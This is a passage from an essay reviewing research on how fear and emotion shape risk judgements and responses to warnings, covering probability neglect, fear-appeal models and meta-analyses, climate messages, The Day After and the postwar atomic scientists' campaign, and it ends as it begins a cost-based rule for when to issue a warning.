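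To test it, they gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology and asked about the other. Somebody might read only that nuclear power has great benefits, then rate its risk. People who read about high benefits rated the risk lower, and people who read about high risks rated the benefits lower. The abstract of a later replication gives the original correlation between the two judgements as −0.74, with a wide confidence interval of −0.92 to −0.30.

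*Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendić and colleagues, 2021) reports the replication, which consisted of two larger studies and mostly succeeded. Judgements of risk and benefit were again strongly and negatively related for three technologies. The one exception to the replication's success was that telling people the benefits were low did not make them think the risks were higher. If that holds outside the laboratory, campaigners can't make a technology seem dangerous just by saying that its benefits are low.

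In these experiments, researchers changed what people knew and inferred their feelings from their answers. But participants could have reached the same answers by reasoning. They might have taken high benefits as a sign of competent engineers, who would also keep the risks down. Other reasoning would push the two ratings in the same direction, such as the thought that governments wouldn't tolerate a very dangerous technology unless it was also very useful. Efendić and colleagues found some evidence that the relation between the ratings depends on people's mood at the time, which favours the explanation based on feeling.

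Most theories of choice assumed that people assess how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, then combine the two. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposed that what people feel at the moment of decision can also drive their behaviour directly, even against their own assessment. The affect heuristic describes a nervous passenger who thinks flying is more dangerous because she dislikes it. The "risk as feelings" hypothesis also covers a passenger who knows flying is safe but takes the train because she is afraid.

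A person who refuses to fly may not be making a mistake. Sunstein pointed out that some people who refuse accept that the statistical risk is tiny, but want to avoid the anxiety of the flight. Several hours of dread are bad in themselves, even if a crash is very unlikely.

### Probability neglect

Sunstein's main claim in 2002 was that strong feelings about a bad outcome cause probability neglect. Large differences in probability often still affect behaviour, he wrote, but less than standard theory predicts. He also thought people would neglect probability less when they could see what they lost by it. He cited a study in which frequent flyers, who spend more hours in security queues, were willing to give up less money and time to reduce a remote risk of an air disaster.

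The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). People said how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Some were told the chance was 1 percent and others that it was 99 percent. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) gives the median prices as $7 and $10, so the price at 99 percent was only 1.43 times the price at 1 percent. When the threat was a $20 penalty, it was 18 times the price at 1 percent.

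Sunstein and Zeckhauser treat this as evidence of overreaction to small risks. But if avoiding a remote chance of a shock is worth $7, then $10 looks like a low price for avoiding an almost certain one. The two prices show that people were insensitive to the probability, but not whether they worried too much at 1 percent or too little at 99 percent. Nobody in the experiment faced a shock, and each person saw only one of the two probabilities. Someone who saw both might have noticed the inconsistency and changed their answer.

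Sunstein and Zeckhauser tried to hold the danger constant and change only its description. They asked students at Harvard Law School how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, while the others also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and eats away at the internal organs. The average answers were as follows.

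| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

Students who read a plain description of death from cancer would pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, while those who read a gruesome description would pay hardly any more. The gruesome description added little information, since many cancer deaths are like this, but it more than tripled what students would pay to remove the smaller risk. Some groups had as few as 13 students, so the result is only suggestive. If it is right, a message can strengthen people's reaction to a danger without giving them much new evidence about it, which is close to the definition of inflaming.

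A single word can sometimes have a similar effect. In a study that Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against losses from any cause. The broader policy covers terrorism too, so it cannot be worth less.

### How much a 1 percent chance counts

Economists and psychologists describe insensitivity to probability with a weighting function, which converts the stated probability p into a decision weight w(p), the amount that p counts for in a choice. The idea belongs to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. One common version is

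w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

γ measures how sensitive a person is to differences in probability. When γ is 1, she is fully sensitive, and when it is 0, she treats every probability between impossible and certain alike. δ raises or lowers the whole curve. When δ and γ are both 1, she weights each probability at its actual value.

If δ stays at 1, a γ of 0.6 turns a 1 percent chance into 0.063 / (0.063 + 0.994), or about 0.06. A γ of 0.3 turns it into 0.251 / (0.251 + 0.997), or about 0.20.

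| Stated chance | Weight when γ = 1 | Weight when γ = 0.6 | Weight when γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 80% |

Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that strong feelings lower γ, which makes the curve steeper near zero and near certainty, and flatter in between. Going from no chance to a small chance then matters a great deal, but a further rise to a middling chance matters little.

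The shock prices give a rough estimate of how big the change might be. If people's prices are proportional to their decision weights and δ is 1, the price at 99 percent divided by the price at 1 percent equals 99^γ. The price for the money penalty rose 18-fold, which gives a γ of about 0.63. The price for the shock rose 1.43-fold, which gives a γ of about 0.08 and means that a 1 percent chance of a shock gets a decision weight of about 41 percent.

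The decision weight a person gives a risk can differ from their belief about its probability. Someone who acts as if a 1 percent chance were 20 percent may still say "one in a hundred" when asked how likely it is, so a survey of people's estimates can miss probability neglect entirely.

### Later tests

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) improved on the shock experiment by comparing each person's choices about drugs with the same person's choices about money. Forty students in Basel said how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve drug side effects, such as insomnia, fever or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs, and between pairs of money gambles that replaced each side effect with the amount the student had named.

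Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15 percent chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10 percent chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so she will choose B if she weighs outcomes by their probability. If she instead follows the rule psychologists call minimax, and compares only the worst that each drug can do, she will choose A because she dislikes fever less.

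Students' choices between drugs differed from their choices between the matching gambles 46 percent of the time. When the choices were about money, 60 percent of students fitted the expected-value rule and 5 percent fitted minimax. For side effects, the figures were 30 percent and 45 percent. The researchers deliberately built problems on which the two rules would often disagree, so such reversals are probably less common in everyday life.

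In another experiment, 96 students had to click on boxes to reveal the outcomes and probabilities. When money was at stake, they looked up probabilities about as often as outcomes, roughly 5.5 times each per choice. When side effects were at stake, they looked up both somewhat less often, probabilities 4.0 times and outcomes 4.5 times. These students saw the probabilities but mostly seem to have made little use of them.

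Pachur and colleagues also fitted weighting functions to the students' choices. In the clicking experiment, γ, which measures sensitivity to probability, was 0.60 for money and almost zero (0.001) for side effects. But minimax, a rule that ignores probability, explained the choices about side effects equally well. How one should write a warning depends on which explanation is right. If frightened people give small probabilities too much weight, it might help to draw their attention away from the probability. If they disregard probability, it would help to show it more prominently, for instance with a grid of 1,000 houses in which one is coloured red.

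Related experiments found reduced sensitivity to probability even when the money value appeared beside the side effect. The researchers cited this finding in response to the possible objection that students found it harder to combine a word, such as "insomnia", with a percentage than to multiply two numbers.

The evidence is weaker for pleasant outcomes. Students choosing between hotel amenities also reversed their preferences, but the fitted γ barely differed between amenities and money. Rottenstreich and Hsee reported that people preferred an emotionally dull prize when it was certain and an emotionally rich one when the chance was small. According to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's atlas of replications, a large project in 2018 found a very small difference in the opposite direction. That project tested attractive prizes but did not retest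 the shock prices. The case for probability neglect in warnings therefore depends mainly on the studies of unpleasant outcomes, which are the relevant ones. A direct replication of the shock experiment would help test it.

### Fear and anger

The research so far treats bad feeling as one thing. Jennifer Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff separated fear from anger in a national experiment, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). About two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they recruited a representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Some wrote about what frightened them about the attacks and received frightening news reports, while others wrote about what angered them and received reports chosen to anger them.

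People in the fear group gave higher estimates of future risks and planned more precautions than people in the anger group. The same pattern appeared among people who were already fearful or angry before the experiment. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 percent of that gap.

The result fits appraisal theories, which associate fear with uncertainty and anger with confidence. On average, respondents estimated their own chance of being hurt by terrorists within a year at about 20 percent, which was far too high. Anger made the estimates more accurate by lowering them, but like the false rumour about the heater, it did not inform anyone.

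Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a 1998 study that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Although the statistical risk and the consequences were the same, people saw the nuclear waste as much more threatening and were much more willing to act. They responded the same way whether the risk from nuclear waste was one in 100,000 or one in 1,000,000. Sunstein and Zeckhauser attribute this to outrage at a risk that somebody else creates.

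The two findings may be compatible. Lerner and her colleagues made people angry about an attack they already knew about, then asked about the future. The radon study changed who was responsible for the hazard, which could affect how much people trust anyone to control it. An accusation against a company might therefore raise people's estimates by reducing their trust, while the anger it causes makes them more confident. Which effect is stronger must depend on the accusation, and an experiment on fear alone won't show which it is.

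In the laboratory, Alempaki and colleagues reminded more than 1,900 participants of good or bad experiences to change how they felt, and found no systematic effect on their willingness to take risks. People who felt better did take more risks, but fear did not seem to be the reason. The study measured willingness to take risks, not estimates of their size, but the null result is still a reason for caution about claims that a brief fright affects unrelated decisions.

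### When numbers leave people cold

Weak feelings can also lead people to respond poorly to danger. Paul Slovic, who helped develop the affect heuristic, argued that people who see only statistics of mass suffering often feel too little to act. He called this "psychic numbing", a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used in his work on Hiroshima survivors. In a 1997 experiment by Slovic and colleagues, people placed less value on saving 4,500 refugees' lives when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. The 4,500 refugees were about 2 percent of the larger camp and 41 percent of the smaller.

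In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) proposed that people respond fairly steadily to the quantity of something when they value it by calculation, but that quantity makes little difference when they value it by feeling. In one of their experiments, people who saw pandas represented as dots would donate more to save four than to save one, but people who saw cute photographs would donate about the same for either.

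This is the same insensitivity as in the shock experiment, but to quantity instead of probability. People feel nearly as strongly about a 1 percent chance of a single shock as about a 99 percent chance, and nearly as strongly about one panda as about four. So people who judge by feeling can overreact to a remote danger to one person and underreact to a likely danger to thousands. Readers of a sober table of deaths, by contrast, may understand the numbers but not care.

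In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic tested how a personal story and statistics affect donations. They paid people $5 for completing a survey and then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so the statistics seemed to weaken the story's effect.

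Charities and campaigners came to cite the experiment routinely, but when Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated it in a preregistered study in 2023, they found no difference in donations between the identified child and the statistical victims. They also reanalysed the earlier literature and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. The replication was not exact, because its participants made hypothetical donations, while those in 2007 gave away money they had just earned. Still, communicators now have less reason to assume that a named victim will move people more than a statistic will.

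The failure doesn't show that statistics move people, because both kinds of appeal may have had equally weak effects. It also concerns sympathy for strangers, whereas a heater owner who learns that one unit in 1,000 will leak has a personal reason to care.

### Bias or values?

Sunstein's review essay *The Laws of Fear* (2001) draws on research of this kind to argue that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgements. If emotion mainly makes people misjudge probabilities, regulators should try to correct its effects, not give in to them.

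The legal scholar Dan Kahan disputed this account of emotion in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008). He called Sunstein's typical citizen an "irrational weigher", who tries to compare costs and benefits but miscalculates because of fear. Kahan thought that people are more often "cultural evaluators", whose emotions are a way of perceiving what a danger means for the kind of society they want to live in. On this view, someone who values equality may be alarmed by nuclear energy partly because it concentrates power in large companies, while someone who values enterprise and self-reliance may be more alarmed by the regulations that other people demand.

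People with different values fear different things, which is evidence for Kahan's view. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2009, Americans who read the same balanced information about nanotechnology were more divided along cultural lines than those who had not read it. This division would be hard to explain if fear simply made everyone neglect probability.

Sunstein had already answered an earlier form of this argument. In 2006 Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues reviewed his book *Laws of Fear*, and he replied in an essay, *Misfearing*. He accepted that cultural commitments influence what people fear, but he regarded this as another source of error about facts. A person who thinks a power station is more likely to explode because she dislikes the company that owns it is still mistaken. He argued that governments should respond to citizens' values and not to their blunders.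 In a 2002 footnote, he had also conceded that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. In his view, they think less clearly than experts only to the extent that they consider how bad an outcome is and not how likely it is.

Kahan's theory explains little about the shock and side-effect experiments. It is hard to see how a preference for fever over insomnia could reflect a political commitment, and the students in Basel contradicted their own valuations. The arsenic experiment is also hard to explain with his theory, because the gruesome wording added no information about who was responsible for the arsenic or what it meant for society.

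Sunstein has a better case for probability neglect with nuclear waste. People reacted as strongly to a risk of one in 1,000,000 as to a risk of one in 100,000, which looks like probability neglect. But if they objected mainly to a company putting any radioactive waste near their homes without their consent, a tenfold smaller risk would not make the wrong ten times smaller. Sunstein could reply that they should then say they object to the lack of consent, and that they have no reason to rate the health threat higher than that of radon, as they did in that study.

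The two explanations predict different reactions to a correction. A person who has ignored how unlikely a harm is should worry less once someone draws her attention to it. A person who objects to having a risk imposed on her may accept the corrected probability and remain just as opposed. Someone who accuses a warning of inflaming the public would need to know which kind of person it has reached, and can't learn this from a survey that measures only how worried people are.

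## What frightened people do next

After reading an alarming notice, the owner of a faulty gas heater may order the free valve, look for more information about carbon monoxide, or throw the notice away and try not to think about it. People who say that alarming warnings backfire usually expect the last response. Their evidence goes back to 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three illustrated lectures on dental care. A week later, a net 8 percent of the students who heard the most frightening lecture had moved towards the recommended dental practices, compared with a net 36 percent of those who heard the mildest. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach thought anxious listeners protect themselves by letting their attention wander, turning against the speaker, or forgetting the message and playing down the threat.

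Many later experiments found the reverse, with the more frightening message persuading more people. Psychologists needed a theory that could explain both results.

### Controlling the danger or the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). The model builds on a distinction Howard Leventhal drew in 1970 between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

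According to the model, a person who receives a warning first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If the harm seems trivial or irrelevant, she stops there and the warning has no effect. If she feels threatened, she then judges the remedy. Witte separates the two beliefs that make up efficacy because a heater owner may trust the valve (response efficacy) but doubt that she can fit it (self-efficacy). If the notice doesn't mention a remedy, she relies on what she already believes.

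An owner who thinks she can remove the danger tries to remove it, which Witte calls danger control. If she thinks she can't, she tries to reduce her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or decide that whoever wrote the notice is trying to manipulate her. Witte calls this fear control. It interferes with danger control, because someone who has persuaded herself that her heater is safe has no reason to order a valve.

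In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), Witte called the moment when perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the "critical point". Suppose an owner rates both from 0 to 10, and her confidence in the valve is 6. A notice that raises her sense of threat from 2 to 5 makes her more likely to order the valve. A notice that raises it to 8 takes her past the critical point, and she starts managing her fear. If her confidence were 9, the second notice would work better than the first. A designer whose notice has frightened people into denial can therefore either tone it down or explain the remedy better.

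In this model, fear leads people to reject a message, while their beliefs about the threat and the remedy lead them to accept it. This preserves part of the old contrast between feeling and reason, but the beliefs that make people act also frighten them, so a message designer can't easily produce the beliefs or the fear alone.

Witte used the model to explain why official reassurance can fail. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, European governments told their citizens that their own reactors were safe but said little about how they would protect people if an accident happened. In a French poll near two nuclear sites, an average of 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, and 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them. American officials had the opposite problem with radon in basements. They advised testing in 80 million households,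 and the tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded because they didn't feel threatened.

Witte's model fits less well when the remedy is political. Witte suggested that people living beside a reactor, who feel threatened and powerless, might deny the danger, ignore it, or hold angry protests, and she counted all three as fear control. But a protest may be an attempt to get the reactor closed or made safer. People who can't remove a danger alone may believe they could do it together, and the model, which Witte developed largely from health research, doesn't include that belief as a separate factor.

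The critical point is also hard to locate in advance. Threat and efficacy have no common unit, and Witte wrote only that people compare them "in some subjective manner". After a warning fails, one can always say that it went past the critical point. Witte's answer was to measure an audience's beliefs in pilot studies before writing the message, which at least makes the prediction testable.

### Do fear appeals work?

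*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 independent samples from 127 papers, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. That is close to the average effect of vivid messages on attitudes.

Messages that told people what to do had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that didn't. The average effect was also larger for things people need to do only once, such as fitting a valve, than for things they have to keep doing. Very frightening messages worked at least as well as moderately frightening ones, but the extra fear seemed to add little. The researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. This is evidence against Witte's model, which predicts that people will reject a message that describes a severe threat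 without offering a remedy.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a more restrictive conclusion in *Threatening communication*. They blamed flawed methods for the inconsistent results of earlier research, and accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and then measured what people did. Six studies met these criteria.

| | Tannenbaum and colleagues | Peters, Ruiter and Kok |
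|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 248 samples | 6 studies |
| Outcomes | Attitudes, intentions or behaviour | Behaviour only |
| Comparison | More fear against less fear or none | Threat and efficacy varied separately |
| Effect of threat | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without | 0.31 when efficacy was high, none when it was low |

In the six studies, efficacy had an effect of 0.71 when the threat was high and no effect when it was low. Peters and his colleagues advised using threatening messages only when pilot studies show that the campaign raises people's efficacy.

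The results conflict less than the recommendations do. A message without an efficacy statement can still reach people who already believe they can protect themselves. For example, someone who reads only that gum disease is horrible already owns a toothbrush and knows how to use it. The effect of 0.21 may come largely from such people. If so, it is not evidence that fear helps people who see no way to protect themselves.

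The larger disagreement is over what counts as success. People often don't do what they say they intend to do, so an analysis that includes intentions may make fear appeals look more useful than they are. But an estimate from only six studies could change a good deal with the next experiment. Research on vaccination has the same weakness. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, and found that fear appeals generally improved people's search for information, attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated when it included a fear appeal.

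Public bodies also disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour them and that the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, thinks they don't work. When Kok, Peters and others restated their case against fear appeals, other researchers published seven commentaries. One was by Brewer, Hall and Noar, who had run the largest of the cigarette-packet trials.

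Neither meta-analysis contains much about dangers that individuals can't remove. Most fear appeals in this research concern health, where people can protect themselves, for example by using condoms or sunscreen. Someone who reads about a dangerous technology may have no such remedy, and the easiest thing for her to do next is find out more.

### Anxiety and the search for information

In *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000), the political scientists George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen proposed that people act mostly on habit, in politics as in the rest of their lives, and vote for the party they usually vote for. In their theory, a second emotional system monitors for anything new or threatening. When it detects something, the person becomes anxious, stops what she is doing and pays attention. On this view, an anxious citizen comes closer to the ideal of a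 thoughtful voter than a calm one does.

Their evidence came mainly from American election surveys, which ask people whether a candidate has ever made them feel afraid. Voters who felt anxious about their own party's candidate relied less on party loyalty and more on the issues. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz objected in 2008 that cause and effect might be reversed, since people who already dislike a candidate will tend to say he makes them anxious.

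Before a 1998 primary election in Massachusetts, Ted Brader showed 286 people a news broadcast containing a political advertisement. Some saw a critical advertisement with tense music and grim pictures, while others heard the same script without them, so any difference in their responses came from the music and pictures. People who saw the frightening version were more alert to information, and relied less on their earlier preferences and more on their current view of the candidates. They were also easier to persuade, which is good only if the persuader is right.

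In *Anxious Politics* (2015), Bethany Albertson and Shana Kushner Gadarian studied what anxious people choose to read. In one experiment, they asked some participants to list what worried them about immigration and others to list their thoughts about it. Everyone then visited a website with both threatening and unthreatening news stories, and the researchers recorded which stories each person opened. The worried participants were more drawn to the threatening stories. They also remembered more of what those stories contained and agreed with it more.

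Anxiety seems to make people learn, but from a skewed sample. Like the owner who watched the film about a fatal leak, they may learn what can happen but end up with a less accurate idea of how often it does.

Fear can lead people to good or bad sources, depending on who claims to have the answer. Albertson and Gadarian found that people who were anxious about a disease outbreak put more trust in medical experts. On immigration, where there was no similar body of neutral experts, anxious people were more inclined to trust the politicians they associated with a tough line.

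### Climate messages

In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported two British studies of how people respond to images of climate change. Dramatic images attracted attention and made the problem seem important, but they also tended to make it seem remote or make people feel powerless. Images connected with everyday life, such as those showing ways to save energy at home, made people feel more able to act. The studies were small and relied largely on what people said about the images, so they show how viewers felt but not what they would have done.

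A much larger experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), measured several outcomes at once among 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the eleven presented facts about the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of much news coverage, to provoke negative emotions.

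The researchers then measured whether people believed in climate change, whether they supported policies such as a carbon tax, and whether they would share a post about it on social media. Finally, participants could do the tedious task of picking out certain numbers from a page. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

None of the eleven interventions did well on every measure. Belief rose most, by 2.3 percent, when people considered how climate change would affect them and places close to them. Support for policies rose most, by 2.6 percent, when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. Gloomy facts raised willingness to share a post the most, by 12.1 percent. But the post these frightened people were sharing offered a remedy, saying that giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three could cut food-related carbon emissions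 by 60 percent.

No message increased the number of trees planted, and the gloomy message was among four that reduced it. The simplest explanation is that these four were also the longest, and participants may have been tired of the survey by then. When the researchers adjusted for the time each message took, five of the others appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy message did not. Such an adjustment is weaker evidence than random assignment, so the experiment doesn't establish that fear made people less willing to act. Still, the task offered an easy remedy with a guaranteed result, and under Witte's model, a frightened person should act in those conditions.

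The effects also depended on what people already believed. Among participants with low to moderate belief in climate change, the gloomy facts reduced support for climate policies. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find this kind of backfire, but an average over a whole sample could easily hide it. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that belief was high in every country, at about 86 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the sceptics were a minority and their reaction made little difference to the overall result. The backfire matters more to a campaigner who wants to win over doubters than to one who wants supporters to spread the word.

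Calm messages can fail in the same way. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of many approaches, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour. Such feedback is plain and personal, and environmental agencies promote it widely. Some of the failure that critics attribute to fear may occur simply because behaviour is hard to change.

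### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. The producers called it a public service announcement for "ordinary Americans" and said it took no political side. David Craig, who wrote a book about the film, told GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that it was meant to reach the largest possible audience with an urgent message, and that a drama could reach people who didn't watch news programmes about the arms race.

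Both sides in the dispute over nuclear weapons expected the 1983 television film *The Day After* to have a powerful effect. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, describes how campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties and vigils, hoping to recruit people. Supporters of nuclear deterrence warned of panic. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". President Reagan's communications director thought the film would leave people hopeless because it did not say how to prevent a war. Doctors and teachers set up telephone lines for distressed viewers.

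Most of these lines stayed quiet. One operator in Washington said that "we anticipated a panic", but that people had reacted thoughtfully. Some viewers were badly shaken, and a few left the room during the attack. In the studio discussion after the broadcast, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger complained about making policy "by scaring ourselves to death", while members of the audience asked well-informed questions from notes they had taken during the film.

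*War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) tested the mood of 37 viewers immediately before and after viewing. Their average anxiety rose from about 41 to 55 on a standard scale of 20 to 80, and they also became more depressed and hostile. Three days later, the 19 who returned another questionnaire had gone back to their original levels. We can't tell whether the other 18 had too. More than a third of the viewers belonged to groups concerned with nuclear war. In an earlier study, a film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised anxiety by a similar amount.

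Dozens of researchers studied the film's effect on what people believed and wanted. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviews their results. People thought about nuclear war more often after the broadcast, but this faded after several weeks. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman surveyed people before and after the broadcast and found that viewers had become more pessimistic about the supply of food, shelter and medical care after an attack, and about their own chances of survival. Less educated viewers also became more worried.

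These gloomier beliefs were probably more accurate. Two years earlier, a Defense Department official had said that Americans could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and earth, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it". Viewers who stopped believing this had learned something, even though it came from fiction and frightening pictures.

The film hardly changed what viewers wanted the government to do. More than a dozen studies, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, found no effect on views about arms control or defence spending. About 77 percent of Americans already supported a nuclear freeze if the Soviet Union also agreed to one, which left little room for an increase. The film also showed the effects of a nuclear war, which both sides already agreed would be terrible, but they disagreed about how to prevent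 one. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan said that the horror of nuclear war was "why we're doing what we're doing". Overpeck describes a television interview with two politically opposed families, each of which thought the film confirmed its existing views.

More specific information may have a greater effect. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* describes a more recent study in which vivid details of what the weapons do to people made Americans less willing to support their use. The organisation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons and welcomed the result, concluded that campaigners had been too quick to assume that vivid descriptions make an audience disengage. However, people who oppose using a weapon may still want to keep it as a deterrent.

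Studies of *The Day After* disagree about its effect on efficacy, people's belief that they could influence questions of war and peace. Fiske concluded in her review that the film had essentially no effect on this belief, but Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found that the film weakened it. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt more passive about nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less wish to survive it.

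The same respondents were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. This doesn't fit Witte's model, in which people who feel more threatened and less able to do anything about it turn away from the threat. Perhaps the respondents felt obliged to try something they doubted would succeed. Many of the other changes also occurred in people who had not seen the film, so the weeks of publicity must have caused part of the effect. The survey included no group that had missed the publicity, so that part can't be measured.

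Intending to act took frightened people little effort. Those who did act mostly telephoned anti-nuclear organisations to ask for information, as the theory of affective intelligence would predict. Sources differ on whether they also contacted the government. Overpeck writes that the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls, whereas Fiske found no flood of calls or letters.

Her review also compares people who campaigned against nuclear weapons with people who didn't. In surveys of the time, the average American put his chance of dying in a nuclear war at roughly one in three, but seldom worried about it and did nothing. The campaigners thought about nuclear war often and pictured it in concrete detail. They did not expect to survive one, but they believed citizens working together could prevent it, and they had friends and relatives who supported them. These are correlations,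 and campaigning may itself have given people confidence and vivid images. Still, they suggest that a film can give people vivid images of nuclear war without making them confident that they can help prevent it.

Reagan was the viewer with the most power to act. He wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed". According to Overpeck, what Reagan learned about the prospects of a nuclear war led him to speed up research on a missile shield, and he went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe. Craig's book credits the film with helping to end the Cold War, and in 1987 Reagan signed a treaty removing those missiles. But by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, and four years of other events had passed. If the film influenced Reagan at all, it first strengthened his commitment to a remedy that the freeze campaigners opposed.

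### The atomic scientists' campaign

Something similar may have happened on a larger scale after the Second World War. In late 1945, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. They wanted civilians to control atomic energy in the United States and an international authority to control it everywhere. They argued that other countries would soon learn to make the bomb and that no defence against it was possible.

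They used fear openly. In January 1946, the chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine that he was writing to frighten them, and that he and all the scientists he knew were frightened too. The Federation's book *One World or None*, published that spring, began its case by describing what a single bomb would do to New York. Albert Einstein chaired a committee that raised money for the campaign.

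The scientists won part of what they wanted when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, but international control failed. The Soviet Union rejected the terms of a plan that the United States presented to the United Nations that June, and by 1947 the scientists' campaign was fading. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, shared their aim and had helped draft the original American proposal for international control, but he said that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would not get the country anywhere.

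The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the fear raised by the campaign persisted after it had stopped serving the campaign's purpose. Once international control looked impossible, people who dreaded the bomb had a reason to want more bombs than the Soviet Union had, and politicians could use that dread to win support for rearmament and the struggle against communism. In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), Spencer Weart placed more weight on images of doomsday and forbidden knowledge that were much older than the bomb. If he is right, the scientists triggered fears that they had not created and could not direct.

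Boyer's interpretation fits Witte's model. The scientists described a terrible threat and offered a remedy that depended on two hostile governments. When the negotiations failed, people remained afraid and could turn either to another remedy or to denial. There are signs of both. Fiske reviewed surveys from the early 1950s in which 68 percent of Americans expected the military to protect them completely from an atomic attack or at least to prevent heavy damage, although the scientists had told them the opposite.

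But the Cold War could have produced the same result without the scientists. Soviet policy in eastern Europe and the discovery of Soviet spies gave Americans other reasons to want a large arsenal, and they might have wanted it sooner if nobody had campaigned for international control. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, credits public alarm about the bomb with restraining the governments that had it. American support for mutual limits on nuclear weapons also stayed high for decades after 1945, which is hard to explain if fear had turned people against the idea. No one surveyed the same people before and after they heard the scientists' warnings, as researchers did with *The Day After*, so historians have to infer the campaign's effect from what happened afterward.

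## Mistaken alarms and mistaken reassurance

The atomic scientists warned of a nuclear war that has not happened, but that doesn't make their warning a mistake. Whether a warning or a reassurance was justified depends on how likely the harm looked on the evidence of the time and how bad a false alarm or a false reassurance would have been.

### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose a mayor has to decide whether to warn her town of a flood. Let p be the probability of the flood, F the cost of a false alarm (lost wages and a wasted night in a school gym) and M the cost of a miss, meaning the extra damage if the flood comes and nobody has prepared. If she warns, she pays F only when the flood doesn't come, so the expected cost of warning is (1 − p)F. If she says nothing, she pays M only when it does come, so the expected cost of silence is pM. She should warn when silence costs more:

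pM > (1 − p)F.

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so she should warn when

p > F / (F + M).

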